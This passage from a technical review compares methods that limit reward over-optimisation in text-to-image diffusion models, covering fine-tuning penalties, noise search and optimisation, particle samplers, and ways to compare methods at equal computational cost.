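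If early steps decide the composition and late steps the finish, the base model can handle the start and the tuned model the end. Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which Jena and colleagues introduced in 2024, blends the two networks' predictions $f$ at each step:

$$f_{\text{AIG}} = \gamma(t)\, f_{\text{base}} + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\, f_{\text{tuned}}, \qquad \gamma(t) = 1-\left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^{p}$$

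Here $t$ runs from $T$ (pure noise) down to 0. The base model's share falls from 100% at the first step to 0% at the end, with the tuned model making up the rest. The exponent $p$ sets how quickly the share falls. Halfway through, it is 50% for $p=1$, 75% for $p=2$ and 97% for $p=5$. Varying $p$ traces the curve, again without further training.

The researchers compared AIG, at seven values of $p$, with weight scaling and the KL penalty. They plotted the training reward against FID, recall and their two spectral distances. AIG had the best curve for both generators and both rewards, though its lead was smaller for HPSv2. They published the curves only as plots, so the size of the lead is hard to state.

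The comparison favours AIG because all four diversity measures compare a method's images with the base model's images from the same seeds, and AIG starts every image with the base model. The researchers measured rewards on large general prompt sets but diversity on only 40 prompts, which they picked by hand from one of those sets, so a point on the curve doesn't describe a single set of images. The user study partly makes up for these problems, since participants saw the variety directly. The evaluation also included CLIP scores, but no separate measure of artefacts.

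AIG can't easily correct a composition, because it relies on the assumption that every kind of image the base model starts has a high-reward version nearby. Jena and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for changes of style but not for the number or position of objects, and they found no significant improvement in prompt match. If the base model's early steps have already produced the outline of a dog wearing a tie, the tuned model takes over too late to place the tie beside the dog.

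It also slows generation, because every step after the first needs both networks, which almost doubles the number of function evaluations (NFE). ImageReFL (2025) avoids this by switching abruptly from the base model to the tuned one near the end, so each step needs only one network.

ImageReFL's results show why methods should be compared at the same reward, even when people have voted on the images. On SDXL with HPSv2.1, participants preferred ImageReFL's images to ReFL's, but ImageReFL reached a lower reward. An earlier ReFL checkpoint with that same reward might have been just as appealing. The votes therefore show that ReFL's training went too far, but not that switching models works better than stopping sooner. Sorokin and colleagues did measure diversity and held-out preference scores as well as human votes, which is more than most evaluations of the newer training methods cover.

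### Repairing the clipping in GRPO

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, doesn't work as intended for image generators. For each denoising step, GRPO computes the ratio $r$ of the step's likelihood under the new weights to its likelihood under the weights that generated the image. If $r$ rises too far above 1 for an image with an above-average reward, clipping stops the update from raising it further. For an image with a below-average reward, clipping stops the update from lowering $r$ further once it falls too far below 1.

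In language models, the ratio is centred near 1. For image generators it is not. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the old and new means of a step and $\epsilon$ is the random noise in that step, then

$$\log r = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

The first term is always negative, so most ratios are below 1. If the means are two noise standard deviations apart, only 16% of the ratios exceed 1. Images with high rewards seldom reach the upper limit, so training keeps making them more likely. GRPO-Guard removes the negative term and rescales the rest to $-\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon$, which centres the ratio again and makes it vary less between steps. It also evens out the size of the updates, because low-noise steps would otherwise dominate training.

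Wang and colleagues tested GRPO-Guard on SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev, with rewards including text rendering, GenEval and PickScore. Their main illustration plots the optimised score and a separate "gold" score during training. With Flow-GRPO, the gold score keeps falling as the optimised score rises, while with GRPO-Guard it stays stable at a comparable optimised score. Comparing the methods at similar optimised scores is the right approach. However, the gold score comes from a network and cannot replace human ratings, and the paper illustrates the loss of diversity with sample images instead of measuring it.

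### Rewarding rare images

DiverseGRPO changes both the reward and the penalty. For each prompt, it groups the generated images by DreamSim distance and gives every image a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n$ is the size of the image's group. If 20 of 24 images show a face from the front and 4 show it from the side, each front view gets a bonus of 1.10 and each side view gets 2.45. The method multiplies this bonus by 0.7 and adds the result to the preference reward.

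It also drops the variance from the KL formula and penalises $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_{\text{tuned}}-\mu_{\text{base}}\|^2$. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, a given change in the predicted direction then incurs the same penalty at every step. The penalty applies only to the first four steps (SD3.5-M uses ten in training).

| Generator and reward | DreamSim distance, Flow-GRPO | DreamSim distance, DiverseGRPO | FID to base, Flow-GRPO | FID to base, DiverseGRPO |
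|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 56.2 | 43.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| SD3.5-M, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 34.0 | 29.8 |

PickScore was 0.2 to 0.3% higher with DiverseGRPO in all three rows, and ImageReward and CLIP score were also slightly higher. The two runs that optimised PickScore therefore compare the methods at nearly equal reward, and DiverseGRPO does better. DreamSim distance was 14 to 19% higher, partly because training rewarded it. The lower FID is more independent evidence, although the early-step penalty is also meant to keep images close to the base model's.

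Liu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the comparison because they found that it slowed the rise in quality too much. The results therefore show that DiverseGRPO is better than no limiter, but not that it is better than the KL penalty, which is the usual one. The comparison also has no human ratings, and the table doesn't give the base model's diversity, so it doesn't show how much diversity either method lost.

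### Penalising only suspicious scores

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest suspicion values, about a tenth of the total. To calculate these values, it ranks each image within its batch by the optimised score and by the scores from two other networks, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. The suspicion value is the fraction of the batch that the image beats on the optimised score, minus the average fraction it beats on the other two. For example, if the optimised score is text accuracy, an image that beats 95% of the batch on that score but only 20% and 30% on the others has a suspicion value of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

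To preserve variety, GARDO multiplies the advantage of above-average images by their distance from the most similar image in the group. It does not adjust the advantage of below-average images, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

The table shows results for SD3.5-M after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. Diversity is the average distance between the images' DINOv3 features.

| Run | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
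|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

At the matched accuracy of 0.95, GARDO is clearly better than training without a penalty. The run with the KL penalty can't be ranked against GARDO because it has better held-out scores but a much lower reward. GARDO still loses some quality, as its HPSv3 and PickScore values remain below the base model's.

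The evidence is firmer when the training algorithm is DiffusionNFT. Training with a KL penalty for 1,200 steps gave a GenEval accuracy of 0.90, an HPSv3 score of 10.04 and a diversity of 13.70. GARDO reached 0.95, 12.17 and 14.57 in 400 steps. It is ahead on all three measures, so early stopping can't explain the result. But its diversity is still a third below the base model's, which shows that how well GARDO preserves diversity depends on the training algorithm.

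He et al. report five scores as unseen in training, but two of them, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, were used to decide which images to penalise. DINOv3 distance is also both a training signal and the measure of diversity. PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3 are the independent checks. The evaluation includes no FID and no human study.

The same experiments support a much smaller change, which is to stop dividing each advantage in GRPO by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The division gives two images with rewards of 22.50 and 22.51 the same advantages as two with rewards of 20 and 25, even though the first difference is probably noise. In training on text rendering, leaving out the division raised diversity from 18.15 to 19.37 and lowered text accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.92. On GenEval, diversity rose less, from 15.60 to 15.91.

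### Adapting the penalty to the reward

Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), from March 2026, multiplies the KL weight for each image by its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An image that fails the task gets little or no penalty, so the model is free to correct it, while one that already succeeds gets the full penalty because further changes are more likely to exploit the reward than to improve the picture. GARDO's rule is narrower and penalises a high-scoring image only when other networks don't also score it highly.

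CRD also measures distance from the guided base model, even though the tuned model runs without guidance. Unguided SD3.5-M performs poorly, with a GenEval accuracy of 0.24 in Zheng and colleagues' table, so penalising distance from it would pull the images towards that low standard.

The following DrawBench scores come from models trained on GenEval or on text rendering.

| Training reward and method | Task accuracy | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
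|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 0.274 |
| GenEval, DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 | 22.07 | 0.253 |
| GenEval, CRD | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 0.284 |
| Text, Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 0.282 |
| Text, DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 | 0.196 |
| Text, CRD | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |

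On GenEval, CRD beats DiffusionNFT on every score, including the reward. On text rendering, DiffusionNFT has higher accuracy but far worse images, so we can't rank the methods from these two points alone. Flow-GRPO with its ordinary KL penalty has the same text accuracy as CRD and matches or slightly beats it on most scores. CRD's main advantage over Flow-GRPO is therefore speed, as *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* suggests when it describes CRD as a more practical trade-off. The paper reports no diversity measure, FID or human study, and it took DiffusionNFT's results from early checkpoints, where the damage was milder.

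### When the base model is a poor anchor

All these penalties discourage changes from the base model, but developers fine-tune a model because they want it to change. In the exact solution to the penalised problem, an image's probability is proportional to its base probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, so images that the base model rarely makes start at a large disadvantage. Suppose only 1% of base images show the right number of objects, and the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one. The best penalised model is correct 7% of the time at $\beta=0.5$, 36% at $\beta=0.25$ and over 99% at $\beta=0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ enough allows the change developers want, but it also gives less protection against unwanted changes.

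He and colleagues tested this by training on prompts for one to nine objects and then asking for ten or eleven, which the base model almost never gets right.

| Run | Accuracy on trained counts | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
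| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty clearly limited the model's learning. The weaker one slowed learning on the counts used in training but made almost no difference on new counts, so the penalty isn't always what limits new abilities.

GARDO's answer to the problem is to move the anchor. It replaces the reference model with the current one whenever the divergence passes a threshold, and at least every 100 steps. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* explains the danger of doing so. If each round of training reaches its optimum before the anchor moves, then after $K$ rounds

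$$p^{(K)}(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x \mid c)\; e^{K r(x,c)/\beta}$$

Twenty rounds at $\beta=1$ give the same result as one round at $\beta=0.05$. Together, the rounds allow almost unlimited drift, even though the penalty in each one looks strict. Real training doesn't reach the optimum in every round, so the drift is slower than the formula implies. In one of the paper's experiments, however, a reference that followed the model too quickly led to plain text on flat backgrounds. In GARDO's own text-rendering run, the decline was much milder. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03.

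CRD uses two references, a moving one for learning from the reward and a fixed one, the guided base model, to limit the total drift. This is safer than using a moving reference alone, but it works only if the guided model is good enough to be worth staying close to.

AIG and DiverseGRPO make generation stay close to the base model only in the early denoising steps. This suits preference rewards such as PickScore, which mainly change an image's style. It suits GenEval less well, because the number and position of objects depend on those early steps. For such tasks, a penalty that depends on the reward is probably better.

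## What extra generation time buys and costs

Even a generator with fixed weights can over-optimise a reward if it runs for long enough on each image. The first extra evaluations only make denoising more accurate. After that, extra time improves an image only through a search for noise that produces higher-scoring images, and this search can find images that the reward model overrates as well as images that are better.

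### More denoising steps

Using more, smaller denoising steps lets the sampler follow the path from noise to image more accurately. Quality improves quickly at first but levels off after a few dozen steps, because smaller steps don't remove the network's prediction errors. Adding steps cannot over-optimise a reward, because it doesn't use one.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the developers of HPSv3) therefore fixes the length of the final generation and spends all further evaluations on search. The final generation takes 30 evaluations for the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev and 250 for SiT-XL, which generates images for the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

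### Three ways to search for better noise

A search needs a score, which Ma and colleagues call a verifier, and a rule for choosing the next noise to try. They compare three rules.

Random search is best-of-N, with every starting noise drawn independently.

Zero-order search stays near one noise and doesn't need the reward's gradient:

1. Draw one starting noise, the pivot.
2. Make N variations at a fixed distance $\lambda$ from the pivot.
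3. Generate and score an image from each variation.
4. Make the best variation the new pivot, and repeat from step 2.

Search over paths works on half-finished images:

1. Draw N noises and denoise them part of the way.
2. Make M copies of each half-finished image and add different fresh noise to each copy.
3. Denoise the copies by more than the noise just added, so that they make progress overall.
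4. Predict the finished image from each copy with one extra evaluation, score the predictions and keep the N best copies.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left, then choose the best of the N finished images.

More time means more candidates in random search, more rounds in zero-order search and more copies in search over paths.

### Better single images, less variety

On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues used CLIP or DINO as a classifier and kept the image it assigned most strongly to the requested category. They measured the result with FID and Inception Score. Inception Score is high when the Inception network confidently assigns each image to a category and the images together cover many categories.

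As random search continued, Inception Score kept rising, but FID eventually began to worsen. Precision rose while recall fell, so individual images improved but the set became less varied. The researchers describe this as a move towards mode collapse, in which a generator makes only a few kinds of image.

Inception Score did not reflect the loss because it is barely sensitive to variety within a category. The researchers requested images from random categories, so the set covered many of them. A generator that repeated one perfect picture for each category could still get an excellent score.

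In another test, images were chosen by their effect on the FID of the whole set, and FID improved as the search grew. Because the search optimised FID directly, this improvement doesn't prove that the images were better. It does suggest that search need not reduce variety if the score measures the whole set rather than one image at a time.

Ma and colleagues expect the two local methods to overfit less than random search. Random search can choose any starting noise, so the noises it selects for different seeds soon cluster where the verifier's scores are highest. Local search changes each starting noise only slightly, so images from different seeds keep some of their differences. On ImageNet, both local methods reduced the FID problem while Inception Score continued to rise.

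This protection depends on how far the search moves. Increasing the distance $\lambda$ in zero-order search gave the highest Inception Score of the three settings the researchers tried, but FID began to rise after about 1,000 evaluations.

### Searching with one score and checking with the others

For text-to-image generation, the researchers guided each search with one of three scores (Aesthetic Score, CLIPScore or ImageReward) and held out the other two for evaluation. They generated one image for each of DrawBench's 200 prompts with FLUX.1-dev. The search budget was 2,880 evaluations per image, enough for 96 candidates of 30 steps each. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, also graded every image out of 100 on five criteria.

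A fourth verifier, the ensemble, combines the three scores. Because their scales differ, it ranks the candidates by each score and keeps the one with the best average rank.

| Verifier | Search | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | Random | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| Aesthetic Score | Zero-order | 6.33 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 85.90 |
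| CLIPScore | Random | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| CLIPScore | Zero-order | 5.72 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 85.48 |
| ImageReward | Random | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| ImageReward | Zero-order | 5.79 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 86.22 |
| Ensemble | Random | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |
| Ensemble | Zero-order | 5.99 | 0.77 | 1.38 | 87.25 |

(CLIPScore here is multiplied by 2.5, so 0.71 corresponds to about 0.28 on the scale of the earlier tables.)

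Searching with either Aesthetic Score or CLIPScore lowered the other by about 2 to 3%, while searching with ImageReward lowered neither. With random search, the ensemble kept between 46% and 72% of the gain each score achieved as the only verifier, and it had the highest Gemini grade. That grade is the only independent check on the ensemble, because the ensemble optimises the other three scores.

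The grade also gives little information about artefacts. In a run with 64 rounds of ensemble search, the marks rose from 67.58 to 75.38 for originality and from 89.35 to 93.83 for accuracy to the prompt. Visual quality rose only from 93.00 to 93.57, and internal consistency stayed at 97.04. The two criteria most likely to reveal distorted objects therefore show no damage and hardly any improvement.

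An ensemble helps only if all its members suit the task. On T2I-CompBench, whose tests mostly check whether an image matches its prompt, ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories. Searching with Aesthetic Score, which is part of the ensemble, lowered the result for textures from 0.629 to 0.583.

The DrawBench results don't confirm that local search overfits less. Random search reached a higher optimised score than zero-order search with every verifier, and its held-out scores were as good or better, except that its Aesthetic Score was 0.04 lower when CLIPScore was the verifier. But the test used only one image per prompt, so it couldn't measure variety within a prompt, which is where local search helped on ImageNet.

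Ma and colleagues argue that search is safer than fine-tuning because the network doesn't change, so every selected image is one that the base model could have made. This is true of best-of-N, because all its candidates start from ordinary noise. That limits how far image quality can fall, but a large batch can still include an image whose reward is too high. Methods that change the noise by gradient steps don't have this protection.

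### Gradient steps on the noise

Each round of noise optimisation backpropagates through the reward model and all the denoising steps to find how each number in the noise affects the score. It then moves the noise slightly in the direction that raises the score.

On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues found that gradient-based search improved faster than zero-order search at first but had no significant advantage as compute grew. They estimated that each round with gradients uses three times as much compute as a round without them.

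Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, made gradient-based optimisation much more effective by using a stochastic sampler. Their method, DNO, optimises both the starting noise and the noise the sampler adds at each of 50 steps. A deterministic sampler is equivalent to one particular choice of the added noises, so optimising them can reach a reward at least as high. In practice, the reward also rose faster. The method takes minutes per image on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator used in most of the experiments.

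Optimisation can make the noise stop looking random, and the image may then no longer match the prompt. When Tang and colleagues rewarded brightness, measured as the average pixel value, the image for "black duck" showed a white duck after 50 gradient steps.

They trace this failure to a property of high-dimensional random noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from 16,384 random numbers, and the length of this noise vector (the square root of the sum of squares) is almost always within 2 of 128. A vector of zeros has the highest probability density, yet random sampling would practically never produce anything near it. The network learned to denoise typical noise, so its predictions become unreliable when gradient steps move the noise into regions not covered in training.

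DNO's remedy is a penalty on improbable noise. It divides the noise into $m$ short vectors $z_i$ of $k$ numbers each, usually pairs ($k=2$), and computes two deviations:

$$M_1 = \Big\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i\Big\|, \qquad M_2 = \Big\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i z_i^\top - I\Big\|$$

$M_1$ shows whether the average has moved away from 0. $M_2$ shows whether the numbers vary too much or too little, or have become correlated within pairs. Known inequalities limit how likely random noise is to deviate this much. For the average, the limit is

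$$p_1 = 2e^{-m M_1^2/2k}$$

capped at 1. For 16,384 numbers in pairs, an $M_1$ of 0.016 is typical and has no penalty, while an $M_1$ of 0.05 gives a limit of about 1%. A similar formula gives $p_2$ from $M_2$. DNO then maximises

$$r(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_1 + \log p_2\big]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty and the average runs over random shuffles of the noise. Shuffling doesn't change how probable random noise is, but it pairs up different numbers and so reveals correlations that one fixed pairing would miss.

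In tests that rewarded brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones, the penalty slowed optimisation slightly but made images match their prompts better throughout, as measured by CLIP and a second image-text score. At almost equal reward, the sample images with the penalty were more likely to show an animal of the right colour.

The benefit was smaller for learned preferences, which conflict less with the prompt. When the researchers optimised Aesthetic Score without the penalty, HPSv2 and PickScore fell. The penalty prevented this without noticeably slowing the rise in Aesthetic Score. However, HPSv2 and PickScore are similar networks, so together they provide little more than one independent check.

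### Keeping the image close instead of the noise

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that a penalty on the noise isn't enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their proof uses a simplified generator that multiplies the picture by a constant $\theta$ at each step and adds random noise. The KL divergence between the outputs from two starting noises is the squared distance between the noises times a factor that grows with $\theta$, so no single limit on noise distance works for every network. But the factor is fixed for any given network, so limiting the noise distance still limits the change in the output somewhat.

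DNO's penalty doesn't limit the distance at all. It only requires the noise to look random, and two unrelated random noises both pass that test even though they produce different pictures. A gradient method can therefore reach a noise that looks random but produces an image the base model would almost never make for that prompt.

MIRA penalises changes along the path to the image. At each step, the network's output gives a score vector $s$, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. (This is separate from the reward score.) MIRA compares the lengths of these vectors on the path from the original noise $z_0$ and on the path from the optimised noise $z$, and minimises

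$$-r(x) + \beta \sum_t \sigma_t^2\Big(\|s(x_t \mid z_0)\|^2 - \|s(x_t \mid z)\|^2\Big)$$

The weight $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise variance at each step. Zhai and colleagues derive the sum as an approximate upper bound on the KL divergence between the two image distributions. The sum measures distance only loosely, because it equals zero whenever the two weighted totals match, even if the images differ, and it can be negative, unlike a KL divergence.

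In their tests on 45 animal prompts, this measure stayed near zero for MIRA and grew steadily for DNO, which used its own penalty. Because MIRA optimises the measure, the CMMD results are better evidence. The CMMD distance from 900 images generated by the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was 0.281 for DNO's images and 0.063 for MIRA's.

The two methods also reached very different rewards, however. The table shows results for images optimised for Aesthetic Score.

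| Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.07 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 22.96 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 |

The base model's Aesthetic Score is 5.37. DNO raised it by 3.68 points and MIRA by 0.28. A second table gives best-of-50 a score of 6.04, a gain of 0.67 points, which is more than twice MIRA's.

When 100 volunteers compared MIRA and DNO images for the same prompts, they preferred MIRA 80.3% of the time. This is strong evidence that DNO had optimised the reward too far. It doesn't show that MIRA's penalty works better than stopping DNO early, because nobody compared the methods at equal reward. Zhai and colleagues note that early stopping would give a higher CLIPScore and a lower reward.

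MIRA's lead was smaller on newer generators. When optimising HPSv2, it won 55.8% of comparisons with DNO on SDXL and 63.4% of comparisons with ReNO, another noise optimiser, on SDXL-Turbo.

Many of the paper's other win rates come from GPT-4o, which had instructions to avoid oversaturated, oversharpened and unnaturally lit images. Noise optimisation tends to cause these faults, so GPT-4o was well prepared to detect them, but its win rates aren't neutral estimates of what people prefer.

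More denoising steps can also make over-optimisation easier. DNO's Aesthetic Score rose sharply with the number of steps, while MIRA's stayed almost flat. Zhai and colleagues treat such a rise as a sign of reward hacking. The rise alone doesn't prove it, because each extra step gives DNO another set of random numbers to optimise, which should raise the reward whether or not the images get worse.

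MIRA also has a version for rewards without a gradient, such as how small the compressed image file is. It generates two images, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred and updates both noises. In the published examples, DNO reduced a blue pig to a nearly blank picture, while this version kept the pig recognisable.

### Samplers that aim at a fixed target

The methods above look for the highest reward, with or without a penalty. Feynman-Kac (FK) steering and DAS, both from 2025, instead try to draw random images from the solution to the KL-penalised problem, $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ up to a constant. Methods of this kind follow several images, called particles, at once:

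1. Start several images from different noises and denoise them part of the way with a stochastic sampler.
2. Predict the finished version of each image and score it.
3. Draw a new group from the old one, giving each image a chance that grows exponentially with its reward. High-scoring images are likely to be copied, and low-scoring ones to disappear.
4. Continue denoising. The fresh noise makes the copies differ again. Repeat from step 2.

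With $\beta$ held constant, adding particles to a particle sampler brings the output closer to a fixed target, whereas each additional candidate in best-of-N pushes the output further towards the highest reward.

The invented generator with plain, good and overrated images shows the difference. Suppose we pick one of N candidates at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ where $\beta = 0.5$, instead of keeping the highest-scoring one. This is a particle sampler that selects only once, at the end. The table gives mean true quality, which is 1.57 for the base model.

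| Candidates | Best-of-N | Weighted random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.55 | 2.24 |
| 64 | 1.58 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 2.11 |

With the weighted choice, true quality settles at 2.10, which is the true quality of the exact solution for this $\beta$. The weighted choice does worse than best-of-N with 16 candidates, but using too many candidates does far less harm. This protection holds only if $\beta$ is large enough to keep overrated images from dominating the target. Repeated copying can also leave particles with a common ancestor, so a user who wants several pictures may get similar ones.

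Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with these samplers at equal running time on the 45 animal prompts. With Aesthetic Score as the reward, MIRA won 57.8% of comparisons against FK steering (16 particles), 37.8% against DAS (8 particles) and 53.3% against best-of-50. DAS did best, but with only 45 prompts, any result between about 35% and 65% is consistent with a tie, so these results don't establish which method is better. With brightness or darkness as the reward, MIRA won between 73% and 82% of comparisons against each sampler. The base model rarely produces very dark or very bright images, so a method that mostly selects among its images seldom finds one, while a method that follows the reward's gradient can move towards one.

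This comparison used one setting for each sampler, so it doesn't test the main prediction, that held-out scores should level off rather than fall as the number of particles grows.

### Spending the time on variety

Extra time can also make a set of images more varied. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, generate four images for one prompt and optimise their starting noises together to maximise

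$$\frac{\lambda_q}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} r(x_i) + \lambda_d\, V(x_1,\dots,x_4) - \frac{\lambda_n}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathrm{reg}(z_i)$$

The first term rewards the quality of each image, and $V$ rewards the variety of the set. The last term penalises starting noises whose length is unlikely for random noise. The three weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

If $V$ is the average distance between pairs, the optimiser can raise it by making one image very different and leaving the other three alike. Harrington and colleagues therefore prefer measures of the whole set, such as $\log\det(I+K)$, where $K$ is the table of similarities between the images' DINOv2 features. This measure equals $\log 5 = 1.61$ for four identical images and $\log 16 = 2.77$ for four unrelated ones. In a user study, people preferred the sets made with this measure or the Vendi score to those made with the average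 DINOv2 distance.

The researchers tested two generators that need only one or a few denoising steps, so each gradient round is short. The table compares their results with those from ordinary random noise and from a 2025 method by Parmar and colleagues that selects four varied images from 64 candidates.

| Generator | Method | DreamSim distance | Vendi score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | Random noise | 0.262 | 2.00 | 0.284 |
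| SDXL-Turbo | Selection from 64 | 0.336 | 2.77 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Noise optimisation | 0.457 | 4.00 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Random noise | 0.307 | 2.01 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Selection from 64 | 0.413 | 2.47 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Noise optimisation | 0.446 | 2.75 | 0.293 |

On SDXL-Turbo, the Vendi score reached its maximum of 4 for every prompt. This looks like over-optimisation of the diversity measure, because four pictures of the same subject normally have something in common. DreamSim distance, which rose by 74%, is the better indicator of diversity because the Vendi score uses the same DINOv2 similarities as the optimised measure.

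HPSv2 was also part of the objective, so its rise on SDXL-Turbo isn't independent evidence of quality. The FLUX.1-schnell results on long, detailed prompts are a better check. DreamSim distance rose from 0.197 to 0.285, while PickScore, which the method didn't optimise, fell only from 0.217 to 0.215.

One round takes 0.345 seconds on SDXL-Turbo, so the 150 rounds used for the table take about 52 seconds for four images. Much of the benefit comes early. With a similar objective, nine rounds (about 3 seconds) gave more variety than selecting from 64 candidates, which takes 11.2 seconds. The paper reports 2.07 seconds in its own comparison, but that comparison uses a different kind of starting noise for the new method and ordinary noise for the older one.

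That different starting noise is pink noise, which has more large-scale variation than ordinary noise. The researchers tried it because optimisation mostly changed the large-scale patterns in the noise. Without any optimisation, pink noise raised DreamSim distance from 0.262 to 0.296 on SDXL-Turbo, with HPSv2 almost unchanged. On FLUX.1-schnell, it raised the distance from 0.307 to 0.362 but lowered HPSv2 from 0.304 to 0.297. Using pink noise adds no network evaluations.

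None of these experiments used a generator that had lost variety through reward training. Variety may be harder to restore in such a generator, because the method can recover only what the generator can still produce from some starting noise.

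## Choosing a time budget and comparing methods at equal cost

One method may score higher than another only because it used more computation, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. The usual measures of computation are all incomplete. The number of function evaluations (NFE) doesn't include the time spent computing gradients and scoring images, running time depends on the hardware, and neither includes the hours spent training a fine-tuned generator.

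### Units of cost

NFE works well for comparing best-of-16 with best-of-64 on one generator, because every evaluation takes about the same time. It is misleading when a method also needs gradients. In noise optimisation, Tang and colleagues store only some intermediate results and recompute the rest, because storing them all for the backward pass would take too much memory. Each round then includes two forward passes and one backward pass. If the backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, a round takes three times as long as plain generation, which matches the estimate by Ma, Tong and colleagues. Counting only the first forward pass would then leave out two thirds of the time.

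Evaluations can also differ in size. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) search with Infinity, a generator that builds an image in 13 scales from coarse to fine. They count each scale as one evaluation. Their beam search keeps the best few partial images at each scale and tries several continuations of each. It scores 195 finished images with 1,365 evaluations, 46% fewer than the 2,535 random search needs for the same number of images.

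Beam search saves time by reusing the coarse scales. At each scale, it runs 15 candidates through all the remaining scales, for a total of 15 × (13 + 12 + … + 1) = 1,365 scale runs. But it still runs the finest scale 195 times, as random search does, and that scale has the most detail to compute. If each scale took 1.5 times as long as the one before, beam search would save only 15% of the time.

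*ReCache* (Aliev, Neudachina and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger discrepancy for caching, which runs the network in full at only a few denoising steps and fills in the others from stored results. On the video generator HunyuanVideo, two caching methods each ran the network in full seven times, but one needed 10,696 trillion arithmetic operations and the other 1,977 trillion.

The number of candidates is also an unreliable unit for comparing methods. Tang and colleagues tested three ways of estimating a gradient for rewards that don't provide one. The methods used 16, 8 and 4 samples per step, chosen so that each step took roughly the same time. The method with four samples improved the reward fastest.

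Seconds per delivered image include all this computation, but the figure can be interpreted only if the paper names the GPU and batch size. Memory should be reported separately because it determines whether a method can run at all. Tang and colleagues' DNO used about 15 GB when optimising brightness and about 20 GB when optimising preference scores, which is too much for a 16 GB GPU.

### The time spent on scoring

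Scoring an image can take almost no time or nearly as long as generating it. Riise and colleagues timed four scores on an H100 GPU, where the 2-billion-parameter version of Infinity takes 800 ms to generate an image. The last two columns show values calculated for a search over 195 complete images.

| Score | Time per image | Memory | Scoring 195 images | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
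| CLIPScore | 14 ms | 1.6 GB | 2.7 s | 2% |
| Aesthetic Score | 19 ms | 1.6 GB | 3.7 s | 2% |
| ImageReward | 25 ms | 1.7 GB | 4.9 s | 3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (vision-language model) | 500 ms | 15.3 GB | 97.5 s | 38% |

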